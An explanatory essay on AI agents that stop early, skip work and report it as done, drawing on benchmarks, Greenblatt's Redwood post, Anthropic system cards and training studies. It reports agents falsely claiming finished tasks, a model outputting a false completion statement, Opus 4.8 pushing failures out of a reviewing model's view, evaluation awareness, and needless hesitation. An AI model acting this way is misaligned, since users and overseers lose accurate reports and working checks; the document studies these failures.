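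The terminal tasks had many parts, and Li and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 according to how much of the work passed hidden tests. A pass or fail grade would not have distinguished agents that abandoned a task after a few commands from agents that stopped with most of it done. In unsuccessful runs that the model ended itself, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11, while the company's Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51. In 14 runs, agents stopped with a score of at least 0.75. Seven different models did so on the same legal task, each with about 20 minutes left. These agents probably misjudged whether the work was finished.

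*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, gives a better idea of what current agents can complete. It raised the time limit to three hours and the number of tasks to 77, and counted a task as solved at a score of 0.95. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, and the third-best model, Kimi K3, solved 17. Across all 15 models, 16.8 percent of runs succeeded.

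When an agent reports being done, the new harness runs the tests and makes the agent continue if the work fails. GPT-6 Astra first claimed to have finished after a median of seven minutes. In runs they never solved, GPT-6 Astra made an average of 24 such claims and MiniMax M3 an average of 58. In an ordinary harness, the first claim would have ended each run. Vanik's script for Claude Code was a cruder version of the same remedy. It looked for phrases like "good stopping point" and made the agent carry on.

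Extra time helped many runs. Among those with a test result at 30 minutes, the average score rose from 0.29 at that point to 0.43 at the end, and 42 percent of all solutions came after the first hour. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 24 minutes, so some of them may have passed only because the harness rejected an earlier claim. Late solutions don't always reflect persistence, however. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 tended to finish late because each step took more than two minutes, although it needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol.

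### When more persistence makes things worse

Training agents never to give up would be expensive. In the three-hour terminal tests, Li and colleagues estimated that the third hour accounted for 51 percent of the spending and 21 percent of the solutions. A solution found in the first hour cost about $90, compared with $708 in the third. These estimates leave out the discounts that providers often give for text a model has already processed, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, most of the money went to tasks the agents never solved, and a person paying for the work might have preferred that they stop earlier.

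Continuing can also damage finished work. In 65 runs, the final score was clearly lower than it had been after 30 or 60 minutes. This happened mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can undo an earlier one.

Training affects how long an agent persists. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 59,000 records of a stronger model completing terminal tasks. They trained four versions, using roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each record and keeping everything else the same. Each version then attempted every test task eight times.

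| Tokens of each record used in training | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes after recovering from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time in hours | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Dang and colleagues found that the 4K version tended to stop too soon. This is probably because its training records covered only the openings of long jobs and included little of the checking and repair that come later. Any endings in those records came from jobs short enough to fit within the cut-off. With longer records, the model learned to recover from more errors, but the benefit levelled off at 12K.

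At 16K, the model solved three fewer tasks than at 12K, but its average on the tasks it could solve rose from 3.8 to 4.2 successes in eight attempts. Successful runs also became longer, from an average of 10.8 steps to 12.7. The researchers call this over-persistence, meaning that the agent keeps acting when it no longer needs to. The longer runs are consistent with that, though a different mix of solved tasks could also have lengthened them.

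Their explanation for the levelling-off is a trade-off, which they express as a limit on the model's extra error in imitating the complete records:

extra error ≤ B(H) + √2 ΓM √((C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N)

*H* is the number of steps the model sees from each record. *B(H)* is the error from never seeing the later steps, and it shrinks or stays the same as *H* grows. *C(H)* reflects the variety of behaviour the model has to learn. It tends to grow with *H*, because two long jobs can reach very different situations by their hundredth step. More records (*N*) make that variety easier to learn. *Γ* and *M* are constants, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit doesn't hold. The formula concerns errors in imitation, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the 16K model keeps going longer.

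The choice of records mattered as well as their length. Dang and colleagues trained the 8K version further on long records, using only the three-quarters whose later parts it already predicted best. At the full 16K length, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. The number of tasks the model solved in at least six of eight attempts also rose, from nine to 14. Larger models and those trained by reinforcement learning may become over-persistent at a different length, or not at all.

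## Skipping work and reporting it as done

Nolan writes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune about a user who asked Claude Code to go through each of 80 files, flag any problems and fix what it could. Claude Code reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user later found that it had opened only 11.

If an agent stops after 11 files and says so, the user can tell it to continue. This user instead had a report that listed 69 files as done when nobody had looked at them. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly handed in 11 of 81 pages, but the researchers had a scripted check that recorded what was missing. Most users have no such script and may read only the agent's report.

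An agent asked to go through 80 files is likely to end by reporting on 80 files, even if its context window holds results for only 11. The harness may log which files the agent opened, but nothing compares the report with that log unless a developer has added a check.

Russell's case is a second-hand anecdote about an unnamed user, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem last year, according to Nolan, when it said that its coding agent Codex would sometimes falsely claim to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible" programming tasks. One such task was to modify code that didn't exist. No amount of effort would have completed it, so a false report isn't in itself evidence of low effort. Russell's case is different because nothing in the account suggests that the agent was unable to open the rest of the 80 files.

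### Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The most detailed account of this behaviour is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research post in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loosely worded requirements, Opus 4.5 regularly left out some of the work and then reported that it had finished. It listed at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or omitted what it hadn't.

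The model tended to skip parts that were harder, more error-prone, and difficult to check with a program. Greenblatt once gave it a small research project that included reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. Although instructed to be thorough, the model skipped substantial parts and didn't mention them.

An agent that leaves out the parts where a failure would be obvious can produce a better-looking report than it would after an honest attempt. This pattern suggests something more specific than a general drop in effort. Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes from how training rewards work that is hard to grade.

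After a certain point in a long job, Opus 4.5 behaved as if it were "desperate to exit". It made repeated excuses for stopping, including some that contradicted its instructions. If a reviewing model pointed out that something was missing, Opus 4.5 might reply that this was left for future work, that the report already listed it as a limitation, or that there was no time, although nobody had set a time limit. When Greenblatt gave it further tasks, it seemed to do the minimum. Its tone stayed calm, so "desperate" describes only its behavior. It responded much better to people than to other AIs, and a human user only had to hint that something should be done.

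This behaviour usually began late in a session. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window ran out, and Greenblatt suspects that it was trying to get done before compaction. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that "context anxiety" was largely gone in the same model, though Greenblatt's tasks may have been harder than those Anthropic had in mind. Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, showed a milder form of the behaviour that tended to start at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The window still had plenty of room at that point, so running out of space can't be the cause, but the amount of text already in the window might be.

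When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. It was evidently able to check its work using the text it already had. But it may not have noticed the gap when it wrote the report, since the question may have prompted it to make that comparison for the first time. Greenblatt leaves this open.

The wording of such questions can also affect the answer. Greenblatt found that a model may treat a request to look for issues as a hint that there are some, and one model kept asking where the problem was when there was none. To test these admissions fairly, researchers would need to ask the same question after jobs the model had actually finished.

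When questioned about the invented time limits, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to exit. Greenblatt gives this little weight because the model probably can't observe its own workings well enough for its answer to be much more informative than another AI's reading of the transcript.

Opus 4.5 showed several of these habits in one failed job. Greenblatt asked it to convert some code to async, a style of programming in which a program can do other work while it waits, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote a plan that included testing, then wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed.

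In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" and said it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions and use async everywhere. The model did only part of this, again didn't mention what it had left undone, and needed several more reminders.

Saving effort may not have been the only reason. The existing tests used the old functions, so removing those functions meant changing the tests or letting them fail, and Greenblatt suspects training had penalised both. He also attributes some of the failure to a lack of ability.

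In another case, the model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors, but the model reported that the task was done, and Greenblatt discovered the failure only when he tried to use the machines. Mentioning the errors would have taken almost no effort, so a tendency to present work as successful explains the omission better than a tendency to save effort, unless the model had learned that reporting a problem leads to more work.

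All of this rests on one expert's experience, and Greenblatt's use of the models was unusual. He often ran agents for long periods without human involvement, on very hard tasks whose results were difficult to check. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. The post gives no rate for skipped work, and Greenblatt describes his explanations as "a bunch of guesses". He saw fewer badly incomplete jobs from Opus 4.6 but more outright cheating, though his comparison of the two models is weak because his own work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out.

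Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that by April 2027 the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually gone. Both estimates are for tasks that push future models as hard as his own tasks pushed Opus 4.6. He was more confident that early stopping would improve greatly than that overselling would. He also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to judge.

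### Anthropic's tests of diligence

The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 with a *System Card* (2026) that includes four tests of diligence, which measure some of the same habits. Anthropic explains that early models failed to mention problems because they hadn't noticed them, whereas recent models increasingly notice problems and still don't mention them. It therefore argues that such an omission could be a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and not just of ability.

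| Test | Task | What counts as failure | Opus 4.8 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed results | Analyse data that includes faulty entries | Reporting a false number | 0% | None had a perfect score |
| Code summaries | Summarise a coding session that went partly wrong | Leaving out an important failure | 3.7% | Mythos Preview: 27.6% |
| Lazy investigation | Trace a value through misleading code | Giving a wrong answer after cutting corners | 0% | Opus 4.7: 25% |
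| Overconfidence | Give the exact command for an unfamiliar program | Inventing a command, or confirming a wrong one | Near-perfect | Opus 4.7: more than ten times worse |

In the first test, the code might record a broken measurement as 0 instead of dropping it. If three good readings are 20 and the fourth is broken, the average becomes 15 instead of 20. Models that failed usually noticed that the code was questionable but reported its result anyway. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, so this controlled test supports Greenblatt's complaints about that model.

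The summary test comes closest to the 80-file case. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a ready-made record of a coding session with problems such as failed tests or a missing requested feature, then asked for a status report or a description of the changes. They didn't ask whether anything had gone wrong, and in some versions they congratulated the model on a great job. Opus 4.8 left out the important events in 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 27.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic calls this a five-fold drop, but 27.6 is more than seven times 3.7.

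This test measures how the model reports skipped work, separately from whether it skips work. The record was ready-made, so the model hadn't skipped anything itself, and the request for a summary kept it from going back to finish the job. Anthropic acknowledges that the records contain text the model wouldn't have produced and are shorter than many of the sessions in which the problem occurs.

The lazy-investigation test measures whether a model skips work when there is no report that could hide it. For example, a function might silently cap an input, so a program that requests 500 gets 100. The names in the code suggest the wrong answer, and the model can find the right one only by following the value through several files. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the model guessed, although it may have read the files and become confused.

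The overconfidence test has two versions. In one, the model cannot look up the command and should admit that it doesn't know. In the other, the user quotes a colleague's slightly incorrect example, and the model has tools to check it.

Anthropic describes all four as relatively simple "toy" tests. They are also short, which makes them less useful for predicting behaviour in long sessions, where the company thinks these failures are most likely. Greenblatt's problems with Opus 4.6 typically began after half a million tokens. Even a model that scores zero on these tests may sometimes fail. If it passes *n* independent problems without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95 percent confidence level, or about 3 percent for 100 problems.

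### What users of Opus 4.8 reported

People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained of "excessive hesitation and early stopping". The model often paused to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes told users to go to bed. Anthropic notes that not all of this feedback agrees with its measurements. But the feedback and measurements are compatible, since Opus 4.8 could have become more honest about its work while still stopping too soon, because stopping to ask a question doesn't hide anything.

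Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the system card with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview's review said that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped early and presented this as a "principled limitation". It added that, according to internal reports, evidence from inside the model suggested that Opus 4.8 was aware of the shortcut. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable. Such evidence would bear directly on whether a model recognises a gap before anyone asks, a question Greenblatt left open. But this is an AI model's one-line summary of other people's findings, and it doesn't show how strong they were.

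The card also describes five failures from Anthropic's own research work, which staff flagged by hand among about 5,600 sessions. Because the company chose them to illustrate the model's weaknesses, they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

One user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and fix any that failed their automatic checks. Claude repeatedly reported that it was watching them when it wasn't. Sometimes it hadn't launched a helper agent, sometimes the helper had shut down, and sometimes Claude was looking in the wrong place for the results. After being corrected, it wrote itself a rule about how to do the job, then broke the rule several times. More than 2,700 turns into the session, the user asked whether it was really watching the changes, and it said no. This resembles the ready admissions that Greenblatt describes. The cause was partly technical, though,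 since the helpers were shutting down after a single round and Claude was repeating a status line that was no longer true.

In another session, a researcher doubted a label identifying which model had produced a dataset and asked Claude to investigate. Claude's helper agent couldn't settle the question and offered a guess, making clear that it was guessing. Claude reported the guess, which was wrong, as fact and wrote that it had verified this itself, although it had checked only minor details.

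A third user wanted an app to display the language selected for dictation. Claude left out one screen, claiming that the screen had no language setting. When the user asked about this, Claude checked and found one. Claude had skipped work it could easily have done, but it had at least mentioned the omission in its summary.

The other two failures look less like low effort. In one, during a three-day session, Claude ran a scan to test some billing records and reported that it had succeeded, but never looked at the billing output. It had probably lost track of why it was running the scan after fixing a string of technical problems. In the other, it kept suggesting the same unsuitable function after the user had explained why it wouldn't work. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the failures as mostly Claude being "lying, lazy and shortcutting or dropping the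 ball". That description covers several different faults, and a remedy for laziness would do little for an agent that has forgotten the purpose of its task.

### Newer models and real work

Anthropic (2026) measured the honesty of code summaries again for Claude Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), a guide to that model's system card, gives Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had described Opus 4.8's rate as almost 17 times lower than Sonnet 4.6's, a similar ratio, so it probably used the same test for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If so, the more capable Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, and each produced a misleading summary about once in every 20 to 30 attempts.

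The newest models are harder to assess. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found the November models clearer communicators than their predecessors, but a clear report can still leave things out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card on a biology exercise in which Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating the originality of small variations on existing work. These are faults in work that is hard to check, where Greenblatt expected problems to last longest. They could reflect poor judgement more than a lack of effort.

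Newer models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In 43 percent of audit sessions with Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent with Opus 5.5, Anthropic's auditors found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a specific choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If models investigate more carefully during tests, their scores will overstate how diligent they are in real use.

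OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and says it respects the limits of a task and communicates transparently. In OpenAI's tests, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other models. Tests like these should detect an agent that deletes the wrong files, but they might miss one that leaves 69 files unopened, because that does no damage to the computer.

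In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held the models to the standards Epoch expects of human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 65 percent on average.

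A second round in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

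Relying on a first attempt may reflect poor judgement rather than low effort. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that rates its first draft highly has little reason to write a second. A higher effort setting might then only produce more work of the same quality. Greenblatt had written in April that models seem to "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. He suspected that the causes were partly separate from those of the overselling.

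### Remedies and their costs

Greenblatt tried several ways to make Opus 4.5 finish its work. A written instruction to be thorough and not stop early had little effect because the model often ignored it.

Making the model go through a checklist before finishing helped somewhat. But the model would complete part of the list, fix some of the problems it found and skip the remaining steps. Greenblatt had to use forceful, repetitive instructions to make it return to the top of the list each time. The model also tended to write problems down as limitations instead of fixing them.

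To make the model follow the checklist, Greenblatt set up the harness to end a run only after the model output a sentence stating that it had completed the task and every item on the list. Opus 4.5 sometimes output this sentence when it was false. Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but this comes close.

Opus 4.8 once went to more trouble to get past a similar check. In a session that Anthropic monitored, a second model read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and told Opus 4.8 to keep going if it saw signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and concluded that some of the failing tests were not a fair measure of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough successful output to push the earlier failures out of the second model's view. Anthropic describes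 such attempts as very rare. This one took effort, so the model would have looked hard-working by a count of its tokens or tool calls.

Separate reviewers caught more of the skipped work. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 launch another copy of the model to check whether the first had followed the instructions. But the reviewers often accepted the first model's write-up too easily, and when a model launched its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes made the review less critical. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them to ignore existing descriptions of the work and named the kind of cheating to look for, but this requires a person who already has some idea of what might have gone wrong.

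Greenblatt also learned not to mention time, and to set budgets higher than he would have liked, because the model treated any limit as a reason to finish early. If other models do the same, telling agents their budgets could have contributed to some of the early exits in Liu and colleagues' study. Running the same tasks without telling the agents their budgets would test this.

Smaller tasks and fresh contexts helped too. Greenblatt used a planning agent to divide a large job into parts, review each result and create a new task for anything missing. A new worker with an empty context window could then take over. This makes sense if the problem comes from the text that builds up during a session, but each extra worker and review takes time and money. New workers can also be misled by an earlier agent's write-up into thinking that a part is finished. On some jobs, Greenblatt had several agents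 attempt the same task and a reviewer choose the best result, which multiplied the cost again.

A remedy that works for one model can worsen another's results. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps, but without one it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist and had other agents check the work separately. His final system mostly solved unfinished work, but it ran more slowly and produced bloated output. Where the problems were worst, his tailored measures resolved about 80 percent of one and about 50 percent of another.

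For the user with 80 files, a much simpler check would have been enough. If the harness keeps a log of the files an agent has opened, a short program can compare it with the list of files assigned. Without a log, the user could have picked three files at random and looked for evidence that Claude had read them. The chance that all three would be among the 11 it had opened is:

(11 × 10 × 9) / (80 × 79 × 78) ≈ 0.002

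That is about one in 500. Random checks are much less likely to catch small omissions. If the agent had skipped only four files, three random checks would have had a 14 percent chance of finding one of them. Since Greenblatt's models tended to skip the hardest parts, a user with time for only a few checks should start with the hardest files.

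## How training can reward doing less

Greenblatt suspects that Claude Opus 4.5 learned to skip the hardest parts of its work because graders in training didn't penalize it for doing so. Outsiders can't inspect how Anthropic trained the model. But researchers have trained smaller models with rewards they chose themselves, and some of those models also stop too soon.

### From a score to a habit

In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task and a grader gives each one a score, *r*. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group:

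A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes what the model did in that attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that every step of an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

Suppose the invoice agent makes four attempts in training. In two of them, it stops after 60 files, and the grader accepts the work and gives it a 1. In the other two, it keeps going. One finishes and also scores 1, but the other runs into the time limit and scores 0. The average is 0.75, so the software slightly reinforces the three attempts that scored 1. It discourages the run that hit the limit much more strongly, including the steps where that run checked files correctly. This makes stopping at file 60 more likely overall. After many such rounds, the model may stop early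 on a customer's job that has no grader and no time limit, because it uses the same weights.

### Penalties on length and computing cost

Nolan reports that Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, thinks developers overcorrected for long answers. The people who graded answers preferred long ones, which looked more thorough, so models learned to write more. Long answers also cost more, so developers began to reward concise ones. If they push this too far, Singhal says, models do less than the user asked. Yoshua Bengio, who also blames the pressure to save compute, describes laziness as a form of reward hacking in which models take "the path of least resistance". A model might make up research results because that is easier than producing them, and then hide that it did so. Both explanations are plausible, but neither scientist offers measurements or describes how a company trained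 a particular model.

A penalty for long attempts can teach an agent to give up early. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training agents to fix software bugs, considers a penalty that grows with the share of the turn limit an attempt uses. Suppose the limit is 100 turns and the maximum penalty is 0.5. An agent that works for all 100 turns and fails scores −0.5, while one that quits after two turns scores −0.01. On bugs it rarely manages to fix, the agent can therefore score higher by quitting early. To prevent this, *Arctic-SWE* gives −1 to runs that were never valid attempts, while a valid attempt that hits the turn limit is graded as an ordinary failure and gets 0.

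Developers can also apply some penalties only to failed runs. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, penalises idling, going in circles and hitting the limit only when the agent fails. Repeating a search reduces the reward even in a successful run, but otherwise a successful agent can finish early or continue its research without losing reward.

### Runs that hit a limit

Training needs limits on the length of a model's attempts because long attempts take a lot of processor time. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of DeepScaleR, whose developers first capped attempts at 8,000 tokens and later raised the cap to 16,000 and then 24,000. They used about 3,800 hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 70,000 hours for training at full length throughout.

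An attempt that hits the cap usually has no final answer, so it scores zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a misleading signal, because training then penalises correct work done before the cut-off. One remedy is masking, which leaves these attempts out of the update. *Video-o3* (2026), which presents a model that searches long videos for clues, masks attempts that exceed the turn limit.

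A softer remedy is a penalty that starts at a safe length and grows until the limit:

penalty = λ × (length − safe length) / (limit − safe length)

With a safe length of 16,000 tokens and a limit of 20,000, an attempt of 18,000 tokens receives half of the maximum penalty, λ. This avoids a sudden drop to zero, but it still penalizes longer attempts.

The developers of DeepSWE, a programming agent, reported that masking made training more stable. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that with the same method, rewards kept falling until training collapsed. The paper suggests that the results differed because its training data was harder and its model had already practiced on long examples. Training was stable under the paper's own reward scheme, and the agent took more turns as training went on.

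Greenblatt suggests that Opus 4.5 may have faced such a limit in training. If the training harness handled compaction badly or not at all, running past the context window could have meant failing the task.

### Graders that accept unfinished work

A grader can only penalise an omission it detects. Suppose a model grades the invoice agent from its final report. If the report describes the 60 files in detail and omits the other 140, the grader may score the work higher than an honest attempt with visible mistakes.

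Even a grader that always marks answers correctly can reward too little work. If an agent narrows a question down to two possible answers and guesses, it will be right half the time, and those lucky guesses will earn full reward.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any real training run. An agent has done part of a job and can either stop or continue. A successful attempt earns 1. If the agent stops, the grader accepts the unfinished work with probability *q*. If it continues, it hits the limit with probability *t* and earns nothing. Otherwise it succeeds with probability *p*. Continuing also costs *c* in length penalties. Stopping pays better on average when:

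q > (1 − t)p − c

With p = 0.9, t = 0.2 and c = 0.05, continuing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.67. Training therefore teaches the agent to stop if the grader accepts unfinished work 70 percent of the time, and to continue if the grader accepts it 30 percent of the time.

| Conditions | Value of continuing | Lenient grader (q = 0.7) | Strict grader (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.67 | Stop | Continue |
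| No length penalty (c = 0) | 0.72 | Stop no longer pays | Continue |
| No risk of hitting the limit (t = 0) | 0.85 | Stop no longer pays | Continue |
| Harder job (p = 0.4) | 0.27 | Stop | Stop |

With the lenient grader, removing either the length penalty or the limit is enough to make continuing more rewarding than stopping. On the harder job, the agent learns to stop even with the strict grader, which would fit the finding by Liu and colleagues that agents left the largest tasks soonest.

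Masking would also change the result. If the software leaves out the runs that hit the limit, the remaining long runs earn 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 on average, and stopping no longer gives a higher reward, even with the lenient grader.

An agent can learn this habit without any wish to rest. In the inequality, *c* is a number that the training software subtracts from a score, and no term represents tiredness or boredom. A program whose only adjustable number is its probability of stopping would learn the same habit from the same rewards.

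The inequality shows which choice earns more reward, but training may still fail to teach that choice. If the model always stops, training never includes an example where continuing earns more reward. And if every attempt in a group gets the same score, *A* is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Agents that answer before they have the evidence

Sin and colleagues tested this kind of decision in games with a hidden answer. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. The red cylinder must therefore be under cup 2 or cup 4, and lifting either one would show which. The agent can lift another cup or end the game by giving its answer.

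The researchers told three small open models from the Qwen family to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. On a set of games called HiddenGames, the models gave 64 to 97 percent of their answers too early, when the most likely answer given the evidence so far had less than a 95 percent chance of being right.

The models often had the information they needed to avoid guessing too early. When Sin and colleagues had them list the remaining possibilities before each move, a model might write that cups 2 and 4 were still possible and then guess cup 4. The models answered on 3 to 68 percent of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their list still had several answers, depending on the model and the games.

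Rewarding correct final answers didn't fix the problem. Averaged over all the tests, GRPO lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and PPO, another standard method, lowered it by 5.1. One reason may be that rewarding correct answers also rewards lucky guesses. Before training, two of the three models gave about half of their correct answers too early, so roughly as many rewards would have gone to lucky guesses as to well-supported answers.

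This result doesn't fit the simple inequality well. With two cups left, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup reduces the reward very little and shows where the cylinder is. The reward therefore favoured continuing, but the models didn't learn to do so in up to 50 updates. Credit for whole attempts is a crude signal, because when a careful search ends in a wrong answer, every step of the search is penalised. By the end of GRPO training, 19 to 53 percent of the groups also contained no successful attempt, so the model had nothing to learn from in those groups.

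Sin and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, rewards each move separately. The simulator knows the rules of the game, so after every move it can work out the exact probability of each possible answer. A "teacher" program uses these probabilities, *b*, to decide how good each next move would be. The agent's reward for a move *u* depends on how likely the teacher would be to choose it:

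R = log π\*(u | b)

Here π\* is the teacher's probability of making that move. With two cups left, lifting one scores about 0, while guessing scores −7.42 even if the guess is right. One unnecessary lift lowers the score very little, so the agent mainly learns not to answer too soon.

This raised accuracy by 17.1 points on average, and all three models improved on all three sets of tasks. The share of answers given too early fell from 76–87 percent to 44–46 percent. The models apparently learned something fairly general about when to stop, since they also improved on the two sets that weren't used in training. On one of these, which simulates household jobs, one model's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 61.2 percent.

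The models improved mostly by continuing while their own lists still contained several answers. They didn't get better at interpreting evidence or choose more informative moves. On HiddenGames, waiting for more evidence added 26.7 points to accuracy, but the models did slightly worse with the same amount of evidence, which subtracted 8.5 points.

Reminding the agent to check its work was a poor substitute for this training. Before accepting an answer, the harness asked the agent once to check whether it had enough evidence. This raised the original models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on the household jobs, but changed it by less than two points on the other sets of tasks. In the cup game and similar games, the models kept working after only 2 to 17 percent of these checks. Many of Liu and colleagues' agents also stopped working despite being asked a similar question.

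The method needs a task whose rules are fully known. It would not work for 140 unopened invoices, for example, because nobody can calculate the exact chance that they contain an error. It also brought no gain in two of the games, including MineSweeper, where a single move reveals very little. There the agents often kept going without ever answering, and the share of HiddenGames attempts that ended with no answer rose from 7 to 19 percent. Wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence also rose, from between 2 and 4 percent of all attempts to between 10 and 15 percent, because the agents gathered enough evidence more often but then misread it.

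Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, found similar behaviour in models that zoom in on parts of a large picture to find a small detail. They tested two small models. Qwen3-VL-8B gave up or answered too soon in 75.1 percent of its failures, and Gemma4-E4B did so in 85.4 percent. Another AI model sorted the failures into types, and a human agreed with it on 96 percent of a sample of 50.

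Standard reinforcement learning, with a bonus for using fewer turns, raised Qwen's accuracy on hard pictures from 42.5 to 53.8 percent in the first ten training steps. Accuracy showed no lasting gain after that and ended at 50.0 percent, and the model still tended to stop too soon.

Sarch and colleagues then changed training so that when a model answered wrongly, the software deleted the answer, inserted a sentence about needing to inspect another region, and forced the model to zoom in again. Between 18 and 29 percent of the failed attempts then succeeded, so the models could have solved more of the problems than they did. Training on these longer attempts raised Qwen's accuracy to 66.0 percent and made early answers less common. Masking the attempts that ran too long helped much less, probably because an agent that gives up after a few looks never gets near the limit.

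### When agents share a reward

In multi-agent learning, "lazy agent" has the narrower meaning of an agent that contributes little while its partner does the work. If the team gets a single score, an agent that returns a blank reply earns the same reward as the partner that solved the problem.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on maths problems. Both agents use the same weights but have different instructions. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent had far less afterwards, and it often summarised the planner's message or sent a blank one.

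On the MATH500 test, the system scored 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent after it, a difference of three problems out of 500 that could easily be chance. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 percent and restored part of the reasoning agent's influence.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the training formula divides each attempt's update by its number of turns, *T*. The developers meant this to stop long attempts from dominating. But if a two-turn attempt and a four-turn attempt both succeed, each turn gets half the credit in the short one and a quarter in the long one. Training therefore rewards skipping the discussion more strongly, even without a length penalty.

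The formula seems to favour long attempts among failures, although the researchers say it favours short ones there too. A short failure's penalty is divided by fewer turns, so its penalty per turn is larger. The bias towards brevity should therefore come only from attempts that score above average.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. The full remedy also rewards messages that influence later steps and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. With all these changes, the system scored 78.4 percent.

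Economists call a related problem moral hazard in teams. Suppose an agent gives up 0.6 to make an effort that raises the team's output by 1. The team as a whole gains 0.4, but an agent that receives half of the output gets back only 0.5 and ends up 0.1 worse off.

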